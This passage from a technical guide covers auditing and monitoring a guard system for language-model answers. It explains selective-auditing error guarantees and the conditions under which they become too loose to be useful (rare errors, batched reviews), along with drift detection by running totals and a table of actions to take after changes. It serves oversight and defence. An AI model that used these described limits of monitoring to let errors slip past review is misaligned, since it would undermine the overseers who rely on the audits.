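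An earlier check can change the mix of inputs that a later one receives. Liskowski and colleagues expect rows that pass one filter to be harder than average for the next, so their cost calculation allows for up to 50% more referrals to the larger model, a figure they assumed rather than measured. For the same reason, the calibration map for a second check in a guard system should come from answers that reach that check.

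### What an online guarantee covers

Online methods can have guarantees that hold however the traffic changes. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, limit the share of a system's errors that escape review. Their simplest method sends every answer with confidence below a threshold to an expert and spot-checks the rest with probability γ. Whenever the expert finds an error, the threshold changes by

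η × (1 − π − α) ÷ π

where η is a step size, α is the target share of errors that escape, and π is the answer's audit probability, either γ or 1.

With α = 10%, γ = 5% and η = 0.01, an error found by a spot check raises the threshold by 0.17, so the expert sees many more answers, while an error found below the threshold lowers it by 0.001. The first change is much larger because each error found by a spot check represents about 20 errors above the threshold.

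Over any run, the expected number of escaped errors divided by the expected total differs from α by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) ÷ expected number of errors

The permitted gap here is 120 divided by the number of errors. If the system makes 5,000 errors, the share that escapes is between 7.6% and 12.4%, even if an adversary chose the traffic and the confidence scores are useless. Poor scores only lead to more reviews. But if the system makes only 100 errors, the permitted gap is 120 percentage points, so the guarantee doesn't limit the share that escapes.

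When errors are rare, Gibbs and colleagues offer a version of the guarantee that limits escaped errors as a share of all answers. That share can exceed its target by up to 120 divided by the number of answers, or 0.12 percentage points for 100,000 answers. Reviewing in batches weakens the original guarantee, because the 1/γ term grows with the size of the largest batch. With batches of 1,000, the numerator rises from 120 to 20,100, and even 5,000 errors are too few for the guarantee to be useful.

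The method can also recalibrate confidence as it runs by fitting a rising step function to the audited answers, using the same inverse-probability weights. Recalibration leaves the error guarantee intact, and it reduced the number of reviews in most of the tests. The recalibrated scores have a separate, much looser guarantee. With γ = 5%, a ten-step map, 100,000 answers and 90% confidence, sampling error alone adds about 0.12 to the permitted gap. The actual gap may be far smaller, but a limit of 12 percentage points is too loose to establish that a forecast is on the correct side of 0.54%.

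In tests on harmful requests, interview annotation and data labelling, the share of errors that escaped was usually close to the target, though two of the three methods slightly exceeded it on one set of harmful requests. Errors made up 21% and 30% of the two sets of harmful requests, so those tests don't show how the methods would perform when errors are rare. The theory also assumes that the expert is always right and that every review costs the same. It covers only the choice between accepting and reviewing, so it doesn't find the cheapest of several actions, and its guarantee is an average over the whole run, so it doesn't protect individual customers.

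### A monitoring schedule

For every answer, the system should log the raw score, the corrected forecast, H, the chosen action, the result of any check and the audit probability. It should also log the versions of the generator, detector, prompt and document store. The operator needs the raw scores to refit the map later and the audit probabilities to weight the labels.

The operator should audit a random sample of answers from every tier each week. Testing each week's result in a tier at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm in 93% of years, even if nothing changed. A running total, a standard method for detecting changes, uses the evidence better. Suppose the word-overlap tier normally has a risk of 0.3%, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 1.5%. In a uniform random audit, each ungrounded answer adds 1.61 to the total, the natural logarithm of 1.5/0.3, and each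 grounded answer subtracts 0.012, the natural logarithm of 99.7/98.5. The total never falls below zero.

If the alarm sounds at 5, a rise to 1.5% takes about 400 audited answers to detect on average, or two weeks at 200 a week. False alarms would be at least two years apart, by an approximate calculation. Judge labels can speed up detection. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a few human labels with many from a model, and detected a drift in question answering much sooner than human labels alone did. More accurate labelling models gave tighter limits on the error rate.

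For planned changes, *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of labelled items and rerunning it whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or text-generation settings change. If reliability falls noticeably, the operator should pause or return to the old version. In a guard system, rerunning the set tests whether the detector still gives old answers the same scores. If the generator changes, its new answers need new labels.

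The actions in the last column apply at H = 100.

| Event | Test and refit | Guard action meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| The running total in one tier reaches its limit | Label more answers from that tier, then refit on recent labels | The next heavier action for that tier |
| The average forecast no longer matches the audit rate, but the slope is still near 1 | Estimate the new base rate and apply the odds correction | The action chosen by the corrected forecast |
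| New generator | Label its answers, refit the map and measure catch rates again | Judge model for every answer |
| New detector version or numerical precision | Rerun the fixed set and refit if scores have moved | The old version, or the judge if it is unavailable |
| New language, document type or customer | Label a sample from that group | Judge model for that group |
| New judge version, or a new generator for it to assess | Measure sensitivity and specificity again | Human labels for the audits |

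After an alarm, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* advises suspending the old calibration guarantees and rebuilding them from new data. While the base rate is unknown, it is safer to check every answer with the judge than with the entailment model. At a base rate of 30%, the judge costs 1.9 per answer and the entailment model 3.2, but at 2% they cost 1.06 and 0.40. Labelling a random sample of 100 answers is often enough to choose between them. If five or fewer are ungrounded, the 95% interval for the base rate lies below 11.4%, and the operator can switch to the entailment model until there are enough labels to refit the forecasts.
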